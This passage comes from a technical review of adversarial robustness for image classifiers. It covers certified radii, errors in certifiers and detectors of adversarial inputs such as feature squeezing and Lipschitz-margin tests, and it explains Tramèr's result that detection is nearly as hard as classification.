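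A large enough radius can also include perturbations that change what an image shows. Hein and Andriushchenko attacked an image of a 1 on a network trained with their penalty, and an ℓ2 perturbation of 2.6 changed the prediction to 8. The altered digit looked like something between a 1 and an 8, so the new prediction was reasonable. A certified radius of 3 at that image would have required the network to keep classifying the altered digit as a 1. The right radius therefore varies from image to image, but certified accuracy uses one radius for the whole dataset.

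Counting edits has the same problem in text. Changing "now" to "not" takes one substitution and can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### Errors in the certifier

The certificate is proved for exact arithmetic, but a computer calculates the scores and the Lipschitz constant with rounding errors and approximate algorithms. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the published GloRo code while writing a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that can check proofs about programs written in it. In one demonstration, the original code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks produced more adversarial examples within that radius than the certificates allowed.

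Power iteration underestimates a layer's Lipschitz constant if it stops early. A 1% underestimate in each of ten layers makes the certified radius about 10% too large.

Tsuzuku and colleagues derived a correction that turns the estimate into an upper bound, but with a single random starting vector they could prove only that the bound holds with a probability of about 20%. Using 128 starting vectors and taking the largest bound reduces the chance of failure to less than one in a trillion. The certificate is therefore probabilistic too. The calculation is needed only once for each trained network, but it does not account for rounding errors, which require either a separate allowance in the radius or arithmetic that always rounds in the safe direction.

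## Detecting adversarial inputs instead of resisting them

A defender can also leave the classifier as it is and refuse to act on suspicious inputs. Silva and Najafirad name two designs without reviewing them: tests for statistical outliers, and separate networks trained to tell perturbed images from normal ones. A third design compares the classifier's predictions before and after simplifying the image.

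Most detectors compute a score and reject the input if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean inputs. How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the system handles a rejected input. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a human moderator checking an upload, a login system asking for a second proof of identity, and a self-driving car making a safe stop. An unnecessary check by a moderator does much less harm than an unnecessary stop on a motorway.

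### Three ways to score an input

Outlier tests assume that adversarial inputs follow a different distribution from normal ones. Grosse and colleagues tested this in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) by comparing a group of new inputs with a group of clean ones. The test's threshold is its significance level, the share of clean groups it would flag by chance. The test needed 10 to 100 inputs to raise an alarm with confidence, so it can detect an attack but can't identify which image to reject, and a false alarm makes the whole group suspect.

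Feinman and colleagues scored individual images by how densely clean images surround them in a middle layer's representation. A defender can flag any image whose density falls below the level that, say, 95% of clean images exceed. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) object that this method takes a lot of computation and detects only adversarial examples that lie far from clean images.

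Metzen and colleagues instead trained a detector, a small network attached to a middle layer of the classifier. They froze the classifier's weights and trained the detector on clean and adversarial images. It outputs the probability that an image is adversarial, and the defender chooses the cut-off. Grosse and colleagues added an "adversarial" class to the classifier itself, which rejects an image when that class scores highest. This either caught more than 80% of adversarial examples or forced the attacker to increase the perturbation by more than 150%. But it requires retraining the classifier, and Xu, Evans and Qi note that it lowers accuracy on clean images.

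A trained detector may recognise only the attacks it learned from, so researchers also test detectors on other attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, trains on PGD examples and tests on four other kinds of attack. The survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) lists many other signals that detectors can use, including an image's Fourier coefficients and its likelihood under a model of normal images.

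Feature squeezing detects adversarial inputs without needing adversarial examples. Xu, Evans and Qi simplified each image by reducing the number of colour levels or by smoothing it. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, rounding every pixel of a digit to black or white undoes a change of 0.3 to any pixel that was below 0.2 or above 0.8. They then ran the classifier on the original and simplified images. The score is the ℓ1 distance between the two lists of class probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 2. If the probabilities change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.8), the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4.

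They combined several simplifications, kept the largest score, and set the threshold so that at most 5% of a sample of clean images exceeded it. They then tested the detector on other images, using attacks that ignored it:

| Images | Threshold | Adversarial examples caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

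The ImageNet result shows that a threshold chosen on one sample may produce more false alarms on another. Detection rates also vary widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 21% of FGSM examples, although FGSM is one of the simplest attacks. Xu, Evans and Qi suspect that their simplifications work best on small perturbations, and FGSM makes larger ones.

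False alarms also reduce the number of correct answers. The CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 94.8% of clean images, but with a false alarm rate of 4.9%, it could return a correct answer on as few as 90%.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of adversarial inputs and raises a false alarm on 2% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are adversarial and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 clean inputs. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, or about 1 in 22. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

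Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of adversarial examples than real traffic would. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold for 2% false alarms and tests on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. On such a set, 98% of the alarms from the detector in the example would be real. For this reason, Xu, Evans and Qi limited false alarms rather than maximising accuracy on a balanced set. Even so, if 1 input in 1,000 were hostile, only about 1 in 59 alarms from their CIFAR-10 detector would be real.

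### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computation is unlimited, a defense that rejects altered images can withstand at most twice the perturbation budget of one that must classify them correctly.

Call a detector robust at an image if it accepts the clean image with the right label and, for every perturbation up to ε, either gives the right label or rejects the input. Tramèr turned such a detector into a classifier that withstands perturbations up to ε/2:

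1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search every input within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and return that label.

The search always succeeds because the original image is within ε/2 of the perturbed one and the detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the perturbed image, and therefore within ε of the original. The detector is robust up to ε, so the label is right. A detector robust at 8/255 thus gives a classifier robust at 4/255. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

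Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that rejects any input with a differently labelled point within ε/2. The detector cannot accept both an image and an adversarial version of it, because the point halfway between them would then need two labels. It also rejects clean images at which the classifier is not robust, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

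Both searches are intractable for a deep network, so the proof does not give a practical classifier. But neither construction needs more training data. Tramèr argues that robust classification is limited by a lack of data rather than computation, since adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. If so, a claim of very robust detection should be as surprising as the matching claim about classification. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computation at test time would make classifiers more robust.

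### What published detectors implied

Tramèr applied the reduction to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, Tramèr added the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and errors on clean images, and subtracted the total from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of at most 20%, 19% and 5% at an ℓ2 budget of 4. This implies a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, but the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%.

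The results reported for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best then available. For example, feature squeezing's ImageNet results implied 67% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 54% for the best classifier. Another paper reported good results on MNIST at a budget larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. No detector can be reliable at that budget, because an attacker could often replace the image with a genuine one from another class.

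Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks that did not account for the detector. Many detectors failed once attackers accounted for them. The reduction identifies claims that need a stronger test, but it cannot show that a particular detector will fail. The comparison also needs updating as classifiers improve.

The certified results Tramèr compared agree closely with the factor of two. One classifier had 39% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255. That detector did not need the intractable search, so allowing rejection can still save computation.

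The equivalence does not hold for every task. According to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), Gluch and Goldwasser proved that for some generative tasks, detecting adversarial inputs is strictly harder than correcting the model's output.

### Gradients as a warning sign

A small perturbation that changes the answer often leaves the input close to the decision boundary, where the model's probabilities change quickly, as in the tanh example. A defender can therefore penalise the size of the input gradient in training and also use it to detect attacks.

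*Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* tests this idea on CIFAR-10 by rejecting images where the norm of the model's Jacobian exceeds 2.45. This rejected 6% of clean images, 96% of PGD examples and all the examples from two other attacks. When the attacker took the test into account, the test caught only 22% of examples, but the attack needed larger perturbations, with a median ℓ2 norm of 0.81 instead of 0.31 to 0.36. The researchers had probably trained this network with their gradient penalty, since the median for their undefended network was only 0.09.

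Other detectors use the gradient with respect to the weights. *GraN* (Lust, 2020) measures the gradient's norm layer by layer, treating the predicted class as the correct label. *Gradient Similarity* (2018) reports larger norms for adversarial inputs under all but one of the attacks it tests, so it also compares the gradients' directions. *GradID* (2025) measures how many independent directions the gradients span, a number that is lower for adversarial inputs. It detected over 92% of attacks on CIFAR-10, but the paper focuses on attackers who do not adapt to the detector.

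Wu, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, detected adversarial images using the directions of the gradients an attacker would follow from the input. Their detector had an average AUC of 97.9% on CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on ImageNet over five attacks. AUC is the probability that a random adversarial image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. It does not give the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate, the measure that matters when attacks are rare.

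### Guaranteed detection from a Lipschitz constant

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used the margin to guarantee detection. Suppose a clean image has a margin of q(x) and an adversarial version has a margin of q(x̂) in favour of a wrong class. The lead of the right class over that wrong class has fallen by at least q(x) + q(x̂). As in the proof of the certified radius, the lead can fall by at most √2 · L · ε, so

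q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ε − q(x).

The detector has no access to q(x), but q(x) cannot be negative for a correctly classified image. Rejecting every input with a margin of at most √2 · L · ε therefore catches every successful attack within the budget. The detector then accepts only inputs whose certified radius exceeds ε. A margin threshold half as large is enough to protect images that the detector would accept when clean, which is the same factor of two as Tramèr's. This works because an attack must use more than half its budget to overcome the clean image's margin, leaving less than half to build a margin for the wrong class.

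The guarantee can require many false alarms. On SortNet, a network with a known Lipschitz constant, the full threshold rejected 10.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 95% at 1.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant of ordinary networks separately around each input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 0.1, one version of their detector rejected every adversarial example in the test, along with 29.9% of clean images. The estimate was high enough to prove detection for 75% of the adversarial examples, but checking this requires the original clean image, so a defender cannot tell which inputs the proof covers.

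At a budget of 0.5, the same detector rejected 93.6% of clean images. Using an adversarially trained classifier reduced this to 32.2%, because the training enlarged the clean images' margins. Training for robustness can therefore make a detector more useful, although it gives up the advantage of leaving the classifier unchanged.

### Tests with informed attackers

Recent evaluations, including those in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) and *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for moving a detector from one network to another, more often include attackers who know about the detector. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) tested four standard detectors against such attackers on three image datasets. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a 5% false-alarm rate, the detectors caught between 0% and 2.4% of successful attacks.

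Their own detector is a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. They kept the classifier fixed and trained the verifier to predict the correct label for adversarial examples made to fool both networks. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer. Each predicted class has its own threshold, set to reject 5% of clean images.

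Against informed attackers, the verifier detected 39% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10, 42% on SVHN and 47% on STL-10, another ten-class photo dataset. Without the adversarial training, detection on CIFAR-10 fell sharply. Detection also depended on the norm. Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 3, the verifier detected 62% on STL-10 but only 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on SVHN.

The verifier clearly outperformed the standard detectors but still missed more than half of the successful ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. In Finlay and Oberman's tests, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 54% of images at the same ℓ∞ budget, though the comparison is rough because the attacks and networks differed. The verifier's advantage is on clean images, where the original classifier keeps its 93% accuracy except for false alarms.

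### What each approach protects

Derivative-based training tries to keep the answer right under attack. Detection tries to stop anyone from acting on a wrong answer.

| Method | Intended result under attack | Training needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier test or feature squeezing | Rejection | None for the classifier | No |
| Separate detector network | Rejection | The detector | No |
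| Margin test with a known Lipschitz constant | Rejection | A classifier with a known constant | Yes, within the budget |
| Gradient penalty | Correct answer | The classifier | No |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | Correct answer | The classifier | Yes, within the certified radius |

Detection suits an operator who cannot retrain the classifier and has a safe fallback for rejected inputs. It is a poor fit where rejecting an input is itself harmful, because an attacker who only wants to disrupt the system can do so by triggering rejections.
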